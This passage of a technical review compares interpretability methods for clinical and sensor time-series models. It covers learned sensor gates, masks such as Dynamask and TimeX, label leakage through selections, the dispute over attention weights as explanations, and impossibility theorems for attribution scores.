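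Abdullah, Faye and Islam (2023), in *A comparative study on end-to-end deep learning methods for Electroencephalogram channel selection*, tested the same kind of layer in front of six networks, again using the movement data. A convolutional network combined with an LSTM did best, with a mean accuracy of 90.59%.

### Selections that change with the input

In their next design, Strypsteen and Bertrand (2023), in *A distributed neural network architecture for dynamic sensor selection*, let the selection change with every 4.5-second window. Each sensor $m$ gets a score $\alpha_m$ calculated from the current window, and a gate decides whether its signal goes through:

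$$z_m = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \sigma\big((\alpha_m + g_1 - g_2)/\tau\big) > 0.5 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

As before, $\sigma$ converts a score to a number between 0 and 1. The two $g$ terms are Gumbel noise, and $\tau$ is now the temperature. During training, the network uses a straight-through estimator, which means it predicts with the hard 0 or 1 but calculates gradients as if the gate had the soft value. A further penalty keeps each sensor within a budget, such as transmitting in at most half of the windows, to save battery power.

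The selections were much better than random ones, especially when the budget was small. Strypsteen and Bertrand also simulated sensor failure by replacing a quarter of the signals with random noise. The gates learned to block the noise, so sensors transmitted only about 75% of the time even when the budget allowed more. The gated network was more accurate than one that received every signal, including the noise.

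The methods best known for explaining individual predictions work on similar principles. L2X, which Chen, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Explain*, introduced, uses two networks. A selector reads the whole input, scores every part of it and keeps the $k$ highest-scoring parts. A predictor then receives the input with zeros everywhere else and tries to reproduce the output of the model that needs explaining. The two networks train together, using Gumbel-softmax for the selection:

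$$\max\ \mathbb{E}\big[\log q(y \mid x_S)\big]$$

Here $x_S$ is the selected part of the input, $y$ is the original model's output and $q$ is the probability the predictor assigns to $y$. The better the predictor predicts $y$, the more information $x_S$ contains about it. Once trained, the selector explains a new case in a single pass, whereas LIME and KernelSHAP need thousands of evaluations of the original model.

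L2X selects the same number of inputs for every patient, so a patient whose blood pressure alone settles the prediction gets as many highlighted cells as one with a complicated illness. INVASE, by Yoon and colleagues, lets the number vary. It calculates a separate probability for each input, draws the gates at random and adds a penalty for every open gate. It learns by trial and error, raising the probability of selections that led to good predictions. This training is slow. *Hide&Seek* (Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps, 2026) reports that L2X took three seconds to train on 10,000 artificial cases and explain another 10,000, while INVASE took 79 minutes.

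The predictor in L2X is a surrogate trained to match the original model's predictions, according to *Explaining by Removing* (2020), a review of such methods. A selection may therefore show which inputs the surrogate needs, even if the original model relies on others.

### Dynamask: fitting a mask to one patient's record

Masks avoid the surrogate by experimenting on the original model. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2021), in *Explaining Time Series Predictions with Dynamic Masks*, describe Dynamask, which fits a separate mask to each record while leaving the model unchanged. The mask has a number $m_{t,i}$ between 0 and 1 for every time step $t$ and channel $i$. A value of 1 leaves the measurement alone, and lower values replace more of it with an average of its neighbours in time:

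$$\tilde{x}_{t,i} = m_{t,i}\,x_{t,i} + (1 - m_{t,i})\,\mu_{t,i}$$

Suppose a patient's heart rate is 84, 120 and 84 in three consecutive hours. The average is 96, so a mask value of 0.25 for the middle hour changes the 120 to 0.25 × 120 + 0.75 × 96 = 102. Dynamask can also average over past hours only, or blur the signal more smoothly.

The method then looks for the mask that gives the lowest total of three terms:

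$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{error}} + \lambda_a \mathcal{L}_{\text{size}} + \lambda_c \mathcal{L}_{\text{smooth}}$$

The error term measures how far the model's prediction for the altered record is from its original prediction. It does not use the patient's outcome, so Dynamask can explain wrong predictions as well as right ones.

The size term controls how much of the record the mask keeps. The user chooses a fraction $a$, such as 10%. Dynamask sorts all the mask values from lowest to highest and compares them with an ideal list in which 90% of the values are 0 and 10% are 1:

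$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{size}} = \lVert \text{sort}(M) - r_a \rVert^2$$

Here $M$ is the mask and $r_a$ is the ideal list. This limits the selection and pushes the values towards 0 or 1, which makes the mask easier to read. In Crabbé and van der Schaar's MIMIC-III study of death predictions, a record had 31 variables over 48 hours, or 1,488 cells, so a 10% mask would highlight about 149.

The smoothness term adds up the changes between neighbouring time steps:

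$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{smooth}} = \sum_{t,i} |m_{t+1,i} - m_{t,i}|$$

A channel with mask values of 0, 1, 0, 1 adds 3 to this term, while 0, 0, 1, 1 adds only 1. The mask therefore tends to select consecutive hours instead of scattered ones. Users can leave this term out if they have no reason to expect smooth selections.

The fraction $a$ is hard to choose in advance because it is unclear how much of a record the model needs. Dynamask can instead fit masks of different sizes and select the smallest one that keeps the error below a set limit. Crabbé and van der Schaar call this an extremal mask.

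Averaging over neighbouring hours can reveal that a model relies on a sudden change, but not that it relies on a steady level. This is a serious weakness with forward-filled records. In the PhysioNet example, forward-filling copied one lactate measurement into 46 later hours. Averaging identical values leaves them unchanged, so Dynamask can set the mask to 0 for most of that row without changing the input. The mask then marks the lactate level as unimportant, even though the model still receives it in full.

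### Replacing inputs with something better than an average

In *Learning Perturbations to Explain Time Series Predictions*, Enguehard (2023) points out the opposite problem. A signal might have small spikes at regular intervals and one large spike at the end, with the model using only the large one. Blurring a small spike leaves an unusual gap in the pattern, which may change the prediction and make that spike look important. Another small spike would be a better replacement.

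Enguehard's method, which later papers call Extremal Mask, therefore trains a network to produce the replacement values. The altered record is $m \odot x + (1-m) \odot \mathrm{NN}(x)$, and the method minimises

$$\lambda_1 \lVert m \rVert_1 + \lambda_2 \lVert \mathrm{NN}(x) \rVert_1 + \mathcal{L}\big(f(x), f(\tilde{x})\big)$$

Here $f$ is the original model and $\tilde{x}$ is the altered record. The first term keeps the mask small, and the last keeps the prediction close to the original. The middle term pulls the replacements towards zero, which discourages the network from copying the record. If the network did copy it, the mask could be 0 everywhere without changing the prediction, and nothing would look important. Enguehard drops Dynamask's size target because tuning it requires fitting several masks for each record.

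Learned replacement values can still reveal the information that the mask is supposed to hide, because Enguehard's network is rewarded in training for preserving the prediction. *Explaining Time Series via Contrastive and Locally Sparse Perturbations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) objects that both blurred and learned values can stay close enough to the original to carry this information. It also objects to replacing values with zeros or averages, which can produce records unlike anything the model saw in training.

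ContraLSP sorts the replacement records into two groups by similarity and pulls each record towards the other group. The replacement for a patient with a fast heart rate might therefore resemble the record of someone with a slow one. If the prediction hardly changes, the model probably did not need the original values. But values from the opposite group can be evidence for the opposite outcome. The mask may then keep a cell that the model did not need, only because replacing it would push the prediction towards that outcome.

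ContraLSP also changes the mask itself. Each cell gets a gate with random noise $\epsilon$, cut off at 0 and 1:

$$m_{t,i} = \min\big(1, \max(0, \mu'_{t,i} + \epsilon_{t,i})\big)$$

This allows values of exactly 0 or 1. The size penalty is the expected number of gates above zero. A small network replaces Dynamask's smoothness term and adjusts the values $\mu'$ according to trends in the record.

Queen, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2023), in *Encoding Time-Series Explanations through Self-Supervised Model Behavior Consistency*, argue that mask values for time series should always be 0 or 1. Suppose the model responds to whichever hour has the highest value, and two hours have values of 10 and 4. Multiplying them by mask values of 0.5 and 0.9 gives 5 and 3.6. The first hour is still the highest, so the prediction stays the same, but the second hour's higher mask value marks it as more important.

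Their method, TimeX, returns to a surrogate. It makes a copy of the original network and trains the copy on masked records, so the original never has to deal with strange inputs. A second network produces the masks, using Gumbel-softmax and a straight-through estimator to get values of 0 or 1. To keep the copy faithful, TimeX compares how the two networks represent pairs of records internally:

$$\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i,j}\big(D(z_i, z_j) - D(z^E_i, z^E_j)\big)^2$$

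The original represents record $i$ as $z_i$ and the copy as $z^E_i$, and $D$ measures how similar two representations are. If two patients have similar representations in the original, they should in the copy as well. A further term makes the copy reproduce the relationships between the original's predictions. This gives the copy more to match than L2X does, but matching outputs and similarities doesn't guarantee that both networks use the same measurements.

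*TimeX++* (2024) starts from the information bottleneck, the principle that an explanation should keep as little of the input as possible while preserving the input's information about the output. It argues that most existing versions of this goal permit trivial solutions and produce unrealistic records. It changes the goal and trains a network to generate complete records that look realistic, contain the explanation and keep the original label. A follow-up, *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations* (2026), extends the approach to counterfactual explanations, which show how a record must change to get a different prediction.

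*Failure Modes of Time Series Interpretability Algorithms for Critical Care Applications* (2025) applied Dynamask and Extremal Mask to models that update their predictions of organ failure over time. Both methods gave their highest scores shortly before or around the onset of organ failure. The paper recommends learned masks but criticises Dynamask's averaging because it fails to capture links between distant hours.

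### FIT and WinIT: changes in predicted risk

Two other methods don't search for a small set of inputs to keep. They look at how the prediction changes as new measurements arrive. FIT, from Tonekaboni, Campbell and colleagues (2020), in *What went wrong and when?*, asks how much of each change a given measurement can account for. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL), a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

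$$I(S,t) = \mathrm{KL}\big(p(y \mid X_{1:t}) \,\Vert\, p(y \mid X_{1:t-1})\big) - \mathrm{KL}\big(p(y \mid X_{1:t}) \,\Vert\, p(y \mid X_{1:t-1}, x_{S,t})\big)$$

The first part measures the whole change at time $t$. The second measures how much would remain unexplained if only the measurements in $S$ had arrived. Suppose a patient's predicted risk of death rises from 10% to 40% in one hour. The model would have predicted 35% with only the new lactate value and 12% with only the new temperature. The scores are about 0.31 for lactate and 0.06 for temperature, so lactate accounts for nearly all of the rise.

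A measurement can also matter later. A raised lactate at hour 10 might barely affect the prediction until blood pressure falls at hour 14. WinIT, from *Temporal Dependencies in Feature Importance for Time Series Predictions* (2021), therefore adds up each measurement's effect on predictions over a window of $N$ time steps:

$$I(S,a) = \sum_{b=a}^{a+N-1} I(S,a,b)$$

Here $I(S,a,b)$ is the effect of the measurements taken at time $a$ on the prediction at time $b$. Both methods need a model that makes a prediction at every step. FIT also needs a second model to fill in the measurements it treats as missing, so its scores partly depend on how realistic the filled-in values are.

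### What a closed gate guarantees

A closed hard gate removes an input whatever its value, so the input does not influence the output. Attention weights cannot support the same claim, because a small weight can still multiply a large value.

Strypsteen and Bertrand's 2021 layer makes a fixed choice of sensors, so a hospital could unplug the rejected electrodes without changing any predictions. The same is true of any other fixed choice of sensors.

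The claim is weaker when the selection changes from patient to patient, because the selector usually has to read an input before rejecting it. A rejected lactate value never reaches the predictor, but it may have affected which other values were selected. In Strypsteen and Bertrand's 2023 paper, accuracy was slightly lower when each sensor's selection depended only on its own signal than when the selector read all the sensors. Letting every sensor first send a summary of ten numbers, instead of the full 1,125, recovered nearly all of the loss.

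*ASAC* (2019) addresses active sensing, where the stronger claim can hold. In active sensing, a model selects the next measurement using only those it already has, so the value of a test that has not been run cannot influence the model.

### Answers hidden in the selection

A selector that reads the whole record can make the prediction itself and pass it to the predictor through its choice of inputs. Suppose it keeps only the first heart rate reading for patients who are likely to die and only the first temperature reading for everyone else. The predictor can learn to predict death when it receives a heart rate and survival when it receives a temperature, without using either value. Its predictions would be as good as the selector's, but a reader would learn nothing about the illness from the highlighted cells.

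*Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) proves that L2X and INVASE reward this behaviour. If the input completely determines the answer and has at least as many features as there are possible answers, the best solution under a penalty on the number of selected features never selects more than one.

Jethani and colleagues also found this encoding in practice. L2X identified handwritten digits with 96.0% accuracy from a single pixel, although one pixel can't distinguish ten digits that well. To check, they trained a separate network, EVAL-X, on images with a random half of the pixels hidden, so it never learned the selector's code. Its accuracy from the same single pixels was 11.4%, barely better than guessing. For chest X-rays of normal and enlarged hearts, L2X's accuracy fell from 75.0% to 54.0% in the same test.

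A subtler problem is that a selector can omit a measurement that determines which other measurements matter. Jethani and colleagues give the example of troponin in patients with chest pain. Heart imaging is the most useful guide to the risk of death if troponin is raised, but a chest X-ray may be more useful if it is normal. If the selector keeps the imaging for patients with raised troponin and the X-ray for the rest, the predictor can infer the troponin result from which test it receives. Troponin then never appears in the selection, even though every prediction depends on it. In tests on artificial data, L2X and INVASE often left out a variable of this kind.

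*Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage* (2024) gives a formal definition. A selector leaks the label if knowing that it made the selection changes the probability of the outcome. There is no such leak when

$$p(y \mid x_S,\ \text{selector chose } S) = p(y \mid x_S)$$

For example, suppose 10% of all patients with a first heart rate of 90 die, but 95% die among those for whom the selector kept only that reading. The selector's choice then carries most of the information. The paper treats hidden information about unselected inputs, such as troponin, as a separate kind of leak.

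The risk depends on how each method fills the gaps and whether the predictor trains alongside the selector:

| Method | Selection for | Removed inputs become | Predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| EEG layer (2021) | Everyone | Absent | Trained with the selector |
| EEG gates (2023) | Each window | Zeros | Trained with the selector |
| L2X | Each case | Zeros | Trained with the selector |
| Dynamask | Each record | Local averages | Original model |
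| Extremal Mask | Each record | Learned values | Original model |
| TimeX | Each record | Random values, or hidden from attention | Copy trained with the selector |

The 2021 layer makes the same selection for everyone, so the selection can't encode an individual's answer. The 2023 gates could encode it, because the classifier can detect which signals are zero. That doesn't matter for saving battery power, but it would matter if a clinician took the open gates as an explanation. Dynamask's model is never trained with the mask, so it can't learn to infer the answer from the mask's pattern. In TimeX, the model could learn to do this, although random replacement values would make the pattern harder to detect.

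### Blocking the leak

Jethani and colleagues' remedy, REAL-X, trains the predictor on random selections, so it can't learn a code from the selector. The selector then has to find inputs that help this predictor. On the digits, EVAL-X reached 86.7% accuracy from REAL-X's selections and 50.3% from INVASE's. The test somewhat favours REAL-X, because its predictor and EVAL-X learn in the same way. Two radiologists also ranked REAL-X's X-ray selections well above the others, which is evidence that REAL-X's selections are plausible.

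REAL-X may be harder to use on long records. If training hides each of 1,488 cells with a probability of one half, the predictor will usually receive between 700 and 800 of them. A useful explanation might select only 15, so the predictor would have to work from far fewer cells than it ever received in training.

In Hide&Seek, Ellinson and colleagues train the selector and predictor together but replace removed inputs with values drawn at random from other cases. The predictor then has no obvious way to tell a replacement from a real measurement. In their tests on artificial data, this almost eliminated the omission of variables like troponin, even when the inputs were strongly correlated.

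The protection is not complete. Ellinson and colleagues prove that leakage is impossible if the replacements fit the remaining values, but in practice they draw each variable's replacement separately. On hospital data, this could produce a mean blood pressure above the systolic pressure, which a network could learn to recognise as a replacement. A random heart rate in a steady series would also stand out. Ellinson and colleagues tested the method on tables, images and gene data, but not on time series.

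Hide&Seek also doesn't guarantee that removed inputs are kept from the predictor. Its masks can take any value between 0 and 1, and an input counts as selected if its mask value is above 0.5. An input with a mask value of 0.4 therefore counts as removed, even though 40% of its value still reaches the predictor.

### Choosing between redundant sensors

Even without leakage, a selection can be arbitrary. If two electrodes record nearly the same signal, a selector that can keep only a limited number of inputs can drop either one with little effect on the predictions. Laboratory values can overlap too. A gate might keep estimated kidney filtration and reject creatinine, even though laboratories calculate the filtration estimate from creatinine. The final network would then not use the creatinine value, though creatinine may still matter for the patient.

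Gumbel-softmax training can select one of two equally good electrodes by chance. As a channel becomes more likely to be selected, it has more influence on the gradients, which makes it more likely still. Strypsteen and Bertrand describe this feedback as useful because it drives each unit towards a single channel. But it can also amplify a small advantage that random noise gave one of the electrodes early in training. The penalty against duplicates doesn't help, because it prevents choosing the same electrode twice but not choosing two neighbours with almost identical signals.

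Strypsteen and Bertrand's 2023 results are consistent with redundancy among sensors. Halving the transmissions lowered accuracy by about 10% in a network of 4 sensors, but by only about 5% in a network of 16. They explain that the larger network has more overlapping signals, so losing some of them matters less. Correlation also makes it harder to identify the relevant inputs. Ellinson and colleagues tested Hide&Seek on credit card data with strongly correlated variables, after setting which variables determined the outcome. About a third of its selections were wrong in the settings where the relevant variables changed from case to case.

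One remedy is to repeat the training. Strypsteen and Bertrand ranked electrodes by how often they were selected across ten training runs. This gives more information than a single run about which electrodes can replace each other. Another remedy is to group overlapping channels. Crabbé and van der Schaar note that a mask can share one value across several inputs, which keeps or removes them together.

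A different objective can also help when sensors are interchangeable. The masks described above look for the smallest set of inputs that preserves the prediction, so they need only one of two such sensors. Enguehard describes an alternative, the deletion game, which looks for the smallest set whose removal changes the prediction. If either sensor is enough to preserve the prediction, the method has to remove both to change it, so both appear in the selection.

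## Theoretical arguments about what attention weights show

When a display shades one hour more darkly than the others, a clinician will probably assume that this hour influenced the prediction most. If the shading shows attention weights, that assumption can be wrong. A large weight may multiply content close to zero, the content it multiplies may come mostly from other hours, and very different weights may give the same prediction.

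### Large weights on small contents

In the earlier example with two sensors and two windows, heart rate in window 2 had the largest joint weight, 0.60. Now suppose that each content is a single number and that the weighted sum is the risk score:

| Input | Weight | Content | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart rate, window 1 | 0.10 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| Blood pressure, window 1 | 0.10 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
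| Heart rate, window 2 | 0.60 | 0.1 | 0.06 |
| Blood pressure, window 2 | 0.20 | 2.0 | 0.40 |

The score is 0.66. In window 2, heart rate has the largest weight but contributes least, while blood pressure contributes about 60% of the score. Showing a clinician the weights would therefore point them to the wrong sensor. RETAIN's contribution formula avoids this because it includes the content as well as the weights.

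Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, found the same mismatch in BERT, a transformer trained on text. They compared each weight with the length of the content vector it multiplies. Commas, full stops and the marker that separates two passages received large weights, but their vectors were short, so they added little to the output. The rank correlation between weight and vector length was −0.69 for the separator, so the two tended to cancel out, but only −0.06 for ordinary words. Vector length is an imperfect measure of contribution, because a long vector can raise a given output, lower it or leave it unchanged.

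Attention weights must add up to one, so a network may put weight on nearly empty content when a layer requires no information from the record. *Sink vs. diagonal patterns as mechanisms for attention switch and oversmoothing prevention* (2026) proves this for a task in which a model should respond only at a trigger position. A single-layer model that solves the task exactly must put a weight of 1 on the start of the sequence at every other position. If a clinical transformer behaved this way and its sequence began with the hour of admission, that hour would look most important when the layer was retrieving nothing useful.

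### Hidden states that mix the hours

A recurrent network's state at a given hour can consist mostly of information from earlier hours. Suppose an LSTM keeps 90% of its memory at each step and every hour adds the same amount of new content. At hour 10, that hour's own measurements make up about 15% of the memory, and hour 1 makes up 6%. An attention weight of 0.6 on hour 10 therefore falls mostly on content from earlier hours. If the network is bidirectional, processing the record both forwards and backwards, the state also contains information from later hours.

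Transformers have a similar problem after the first layer, because each element then mixes information from several hours. RETAIN and LAXCAT largely avoid it because their weights multiply descriptions of single visits or single windows.

### Different weights, same output

If two sensors have the same content, the output depends only on the sum of their weights. For example, if systolic and mean blood pressure both have a content of 1.0, weights of 0.5 and 0.1 contribute 0.6 in total, and so do weights of 0.1 and 0.5, but a display would highlight a different sensor in each case. Forward-filling creates the same ambiguity over time. If a model encodes each hour separately, shifting weight among 46 copies of one lactate value does not change the output.

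The weights can vary even without correlated inputs. When a prediction depends on a single score $s$, the weights $a_j$ have to satisfy only two equations:

$$\sum_j a_j = 1, \qquad \sum_j a_j u_j = s$$

Here $u_j$ is the content of input $j$. With 48 hours there are 48 weights and two equations, which usually leaves many solutions. In the example above, the score is also about 0.66 if the weights are 0.30 for each input in window 1, and 0.39 for heart rate and 0.01 for blood pressure in window 2. Blood pressure in window 2, which supplied most of the score under the original weights, now supplies almost none.

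These alternatives are weights that someone could insert into a finished model, but training might never produce them. *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* (2026) describes an artificial task that several attention patterns solve equally well, some of them spread over many positions. Training consistently found the sparse pattern. The learned weights are therefore not arbitrary just because alternatives exist. But if two sensors are interchangeable, putting the weight on either one is equally sparse, so a preference for sparsity would not determine which sensor gets it.

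### The dispute over attention in text models

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested whether such problems occur in practice. Their networks took text as input, but two of their tasks used discharge summaries from MIMIC-III. One task was to predict whether a summary had the diagnosis code for diabetes, and the other was to tell acute from chronic anaemia. A bidirectional LSTM processed the summaries, which averaged about 2,000 words, and an attention layer weighted its hidden states.

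They first checked whether the words with the largest weights also had the largest gradients, using Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. On the medical tasks, it averaged between 0.38 and 0.47. With a simpler network that processes each word separately, it rose to 0.68 for diabetes and 0.81 for anaemia. The difference suggests that much of the disagreement arises because the hidden states mix information from different words.

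Jain and Wallace then randomly shuffled the weights 100 times for each text, leaving the hidden states unchanged. Many predictions barely changed, even where the original weights were concentrated on a few words. They also searched for adversarial weights, which differ as much as possible from the originals while keeping the prediction almost the same (within 0.01 for classification). They often found weights that differed from the originals by nearly the maximum possible amount. In a negative film review, for example, the weight moved from "waste" to "was" and the prediction stayed the same.

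For summaries that the network classified as diabetic, however, shuffling the weights changed the predictions substantially, and adversarial weights were hard to find. Jain and Wallace suggest that a few words are near-certain signs of diabetes. Yet these summaries also had the lowest average Kendall's $\tau$ of the medical tasks, 0.38. Jain and Wallace accept that noise from the many words that hardly matter may lower $\tau$, which counts every word, and that gradients are not a ground truth.

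Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, asked the narrower question of whether attention weights identify which hidden states matter to later layers. They set selected weights to zero, rescaled the rest to add up to one, and checked whether the model's decision changed. Their models sorted questions by topic and predicted the ratings of reviews.

Removing the hidden state with the largest attention weight usually affected the output more than removing a random one, but in 84% to 90% of cases neither removal changed the decision. Serrano and Smith then removed hidden states one after another until the decision changed. In ten of the 16 models that mixed information from neighbouring words, removing states in order of their gradients took fewer removals than removing them in order of their weights for more than half of the texts. Ordering them by the product of gradient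 and weight often took slightly fewer still.

In the example with two windows, the gradient of the score with respect to each weight is the window's content, so the gradient times the weight is the window's contribution. The success of this product is evidence that the problem of small contents is real. In models that did not mix words, the weights did about as well as the gradients or better, and far fewer removals changed the decision.

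Rescaling complicates the results of such tests. If we remove heart rate in window 2 from the example and rescale the other weights, the score rises from 0.66 to 1.50, although heart rate contributed only 0.06. The score rises because heart rate's large weight on a small value had kept the average low. Removing blood pressure in window 2 lowers the score to about 0.33. The change is therefore larger for heart rate, but only removing blood pressure could overturn a prediction of high risk.

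Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied to Jain and Wallace in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They objected that the adversarial search treats the weights as free numbers, although the network computes them with parts that it trained together with everything else. They were also unsurprised that alternatives exist when a classifier combines hundreds of words into one number. In their view, attention offers an explanation, not the only possible one. They proposed four tests, three of which produced these F1 scores:

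| Attention weights | Network | Diabetes | Anaemia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | LSTM | 0.775 | 0.938 |
| All equal | LSTM | 0.706 | 0.899 |
| All equal | Simple | 0.404 | 0.873 |
| Learned by the simple network | Simple | 0.699 | 0.920 |
| Copied from the LSTM | Simple | 0.753 | 0.931 |
| Copied from a trained adversary | Simple | 0.503 | 0.932 |

The top two rows show whether the model needs attention. Learned attention weights help with the medical tasks, but on a news task they scored 0.964 and equal weights scored 0.960. Wiegreffe and Pinter write that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". If equal weights work as well as learned ones, it means little that shuffled weights do too.

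They also trained the LSTM eight times from different random starting points. For summaries without diabetes, the weights already differed considerably between runs, which makes Jain and Wallace's adversarial weights less surprising. This is a fair criticism of the adversarial search, but it also gives clinicians little reason to trust the weights as an explanation of why the model predicted no diabetes.

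The simple network, which reads each word on its own, did better with the LSTM's attention weights than with weights it learned itself. The LSTM's weights therefore contain information about individual words that is useful for the task, even though the LSTM mixes information across words. This doesn't prove that the LSTM relied on the words with the highest weights.

For the last test, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a complete second network to imitate the first network's predictions with different attention weights. It minimised

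$$\mathrm{TVD}(\hat{y}_a, \hat{y}_b) - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a \,\Vert\, \alpha_b)$$

With two classes, the total variation distance (TVD) is the difference between the two models' predicted probabilities. The predictions are $\hat{y}$ and the attention weights are $\alpha$, with $a$ marking the adversary and $b$ the original model. $\lambda$ sets how strongly training rewards weights that differ from the original's. For diabetes, one adversary matched the original's F1 score of 0.775, and its predictions differed by only 0.015 on average. Its weights were 0.41 away from the original's on a scale with a maximum of 0.69. Such adversaries were less extreme than Jain and Wallace's, but they are complete models that reach nearly the same predictions with different weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that this should worry anyone who expects attention to give the one faithful explanation.

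They also argue that adversarial weights are less useful, because the simple network scored only 0.503 on diabetes with them. But the adversary in that comparison used a higher $\lambda$, and its own F1 score had fallen to 0.690, so the result doesn't show that the better-performing adversary had poor weights. For anaemia, the adversary's weights worked as well as the original ones.

*Staying True to Your Word* (2020) argues that the test also makes adversaries too hard to find. The second network has to reproduce the original's mistakes as well as its correct answers, which pushes it towards similar patterns in the data and so towards similar weights. Later results suggest that how freely the weights can be changed depends on the task. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that the same method failed to produce different weights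 on two tasks, question answering and judging whether one sentence follows from another.

*Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2021), a review, describes a comparison in which attention weights agreed with other importance measures in tasks with two texts but were not faithful in tasks with one. A network that predicts risk from a single patient's record is more like the single-text case.

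### From words to measurements

Wang, Song and Wang (2026), in *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models*, say that clinical papers often treat attention weights as importance scores. Citing Jain and Wallace, they warn anaesthetists against reading a high weight on one moment of an EEG as the reason for the prediction. But they also say that attention provides "genuine interpretability" for physiological data, because one model's weights matched the known effects of anaesthetics on brain waves. This match makes the weights plausible but does not show that they are faithful.

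Attention weights multiply contents in the same way whether the inputs are heart rates or words. The argument about mixing also applies to any model whose attention weights multiply recurrent states. Non-uniqueness is probably a bigger problem for measurements than for text, because vital signs tend to change together and forward-filling creates exact copies of earlier values.

The numerical results do not carry over, because a correlation of 0.4 on 2,000-word summaries is weak evidence about a grid of 37 channels. The favourable exception for diabetes may not carry over either, since a discharge summary can name the disease or its treatment, while a single measurement is rarely enough to predict whether a patient will die. Whether the decision changes is also a less natural test for a risk model, because it depends on the alarm threshold.

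*CVTA* (Joshi and Hauskrecht, 2026) applied Serrano and Smith's method to PhysioNet measurements. Its model forecasts each variable from every variable's latest value, recent trend and time since last measurement. The attention weights are spread over variables, and no recurrent network mixes the variables' information beforehand. Removing the three variables with the largest weights raised the mean squared error by 0.0417. The error rose from 0.0015 to 0.20 for oxygen saturation and from 0.0013 to 0.0035 for heart rate. Removing the three with the smallest weights had almost no effect, and Joshi and Hauskrecht conclude that the weights are faithful.

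The test is less demanding than it looks. In one creatinine forecast, the three largest weights add up to 0.91. Removing them means multiplying the remaining weights by about 11 to bring their sum back to 1, which is likely to disrupt the forecast whichever variables were removed. Removing weights close to zero will usually change the forecast very little. A comparison with gradient rankings, as in Serrano and Smith's study, would have been more informative.

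CVTA's design also limits what its weights can explain. The model calculates them from the time since each measurement and whether a measurement exists, not from the measured values. Two patients with the same measurement times would get the same weights even if one had a normal lactate and the other a lactate of 17. In Joshi and Hauskrecht's example forecast for a patient with very high lactate, bicarbonate has the largest weight, which they relate to the acid balance of the blood. The link makes medical sense, but the weight can't be a response to this patient's acidosis.

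Most of that forecast also bypasses attention. The model starts from the last lactate value, 16.96, and the two attention branches add 4.13 and 0.24 to reach 21.33. The attention weights therefore apply only to the predicted rise of 4.37.

### What attribution scores cannot guarantee

One response to these problems is to use a method whose scores add up to the model's output. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of such methods, repeats the criticism that a model's output does not uniquely determine its attention weights. It notes that relevance propagation, which traces the output backwards through a transformer, preserves the total at each layer, while attention weights alone do not. Integrated gradients and Shapley values also add up correctly. However, scores with the correct total can still be a poor guide to how the model behaves.

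*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves this for methods that are complete and linear, which include integrated gradients and SHAP. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the patient and its average output over a set of baseline cases. It is linear if, when the model is a sum of separate functions of each input, each input gets the score it would get from its own function alone.

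Suppose a risk model uses only lactate, with a baseline value of 1, and the patient's value is 4. In model A, the predicted risk rises steadily from 10% at the baseline to 40% at 4 and keeps rising after that. In model B, it rises from 10% at the baseline to 50% at a lactate of 3, then falls to 40% at 4. Completeness requires lactate's score to be 30 percentage points in both models. A slightly higher lactate would raise this patient's predicted risk in model A and lower it in model B, but a clinician can't tell from the score which model is in use.

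The theorem extends this to models with many inputs. A rule might use the score to decide whether the model's risk rises or falls with lactate near the patient's value. If the rule is guaranteed to recognise rising models at least 80% of the time, it can't be guaranteed to recognise falling models more than 20% of the time. Someone could offer the same guarantees by ignoring the score and answering "rising" at random 80% of the time, which Bilodeau and colleagues call random guessing.

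The proof assumes that the baseline includes values outside the range around the patient that the question concerns, as it does when the baseline is the training data. It also assumes that the type of model is flexible enough to combine any behaviour near the patient with a wide choice of behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size are flexible enough, but linear models are not, and for them the scores do show the direction of an effect.

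The guarantee covers every model of the given type, including ones that training might never produce. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also trained networks on eight standard tabular and image datasets. They tested how well explanation methods could tell whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that input at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing on both. Plain gradients and LIME did better on simple tables, but no method did well on images.

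The theorem does not cover attention weights, which are generally neither complete nor linear. For integrated gradients, it applies when someone uses the difference from the baseline to answer another question, such as how the prediction would change if the patient's lactate fell slightly. It does not show that the method miscalculates the difference itself. An ordinary gradient reliably shows the effect of very small changes. For larger ones, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend changing the input many times and recording the model's output.

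*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) shows that scores for individual inputs fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated inputs, whereas the negative result from Bilodeau and colleagues requires a flexible type of model. *Sum-of-Parts* also proves a positive result for scores assigned to whole groups, which supports treating overlapping sensors as one unit.

### Rankings of correlated inputs

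In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove that no ranking of correlated inputs can be faithful, stable and complete at once. They use "complete" in a different sense here, to mean that the ranking must place every input above or below every other.

Suppose creatinine and estimated kidney filtration predict an outcome equally well, and two training runs produce equally accurate models, one relying more on creatinine and the other more on filtration. A faithful ranking has to put creatinine first for one model and filtration first for the other. A stable ranking has to keep the same order for both models, and a complete ranking can't leave the two measurements tied, so no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete. The proof assumes only that training can produce both models. Caraker and colleagues checked it with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical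 proofs.

They recommend averaging SHAP importance over at least 25 trained models and reporting interchangeable inputs as tied. This makes the ranking stable, but a hospital uses one model, which may rely almost entirely on creatinine. Reporting a tie would then summarize the data fairly but misdescribe that model. Under the theorem, a ranking can still be faithful to a single model if it is allowed to change when the model is retrained.

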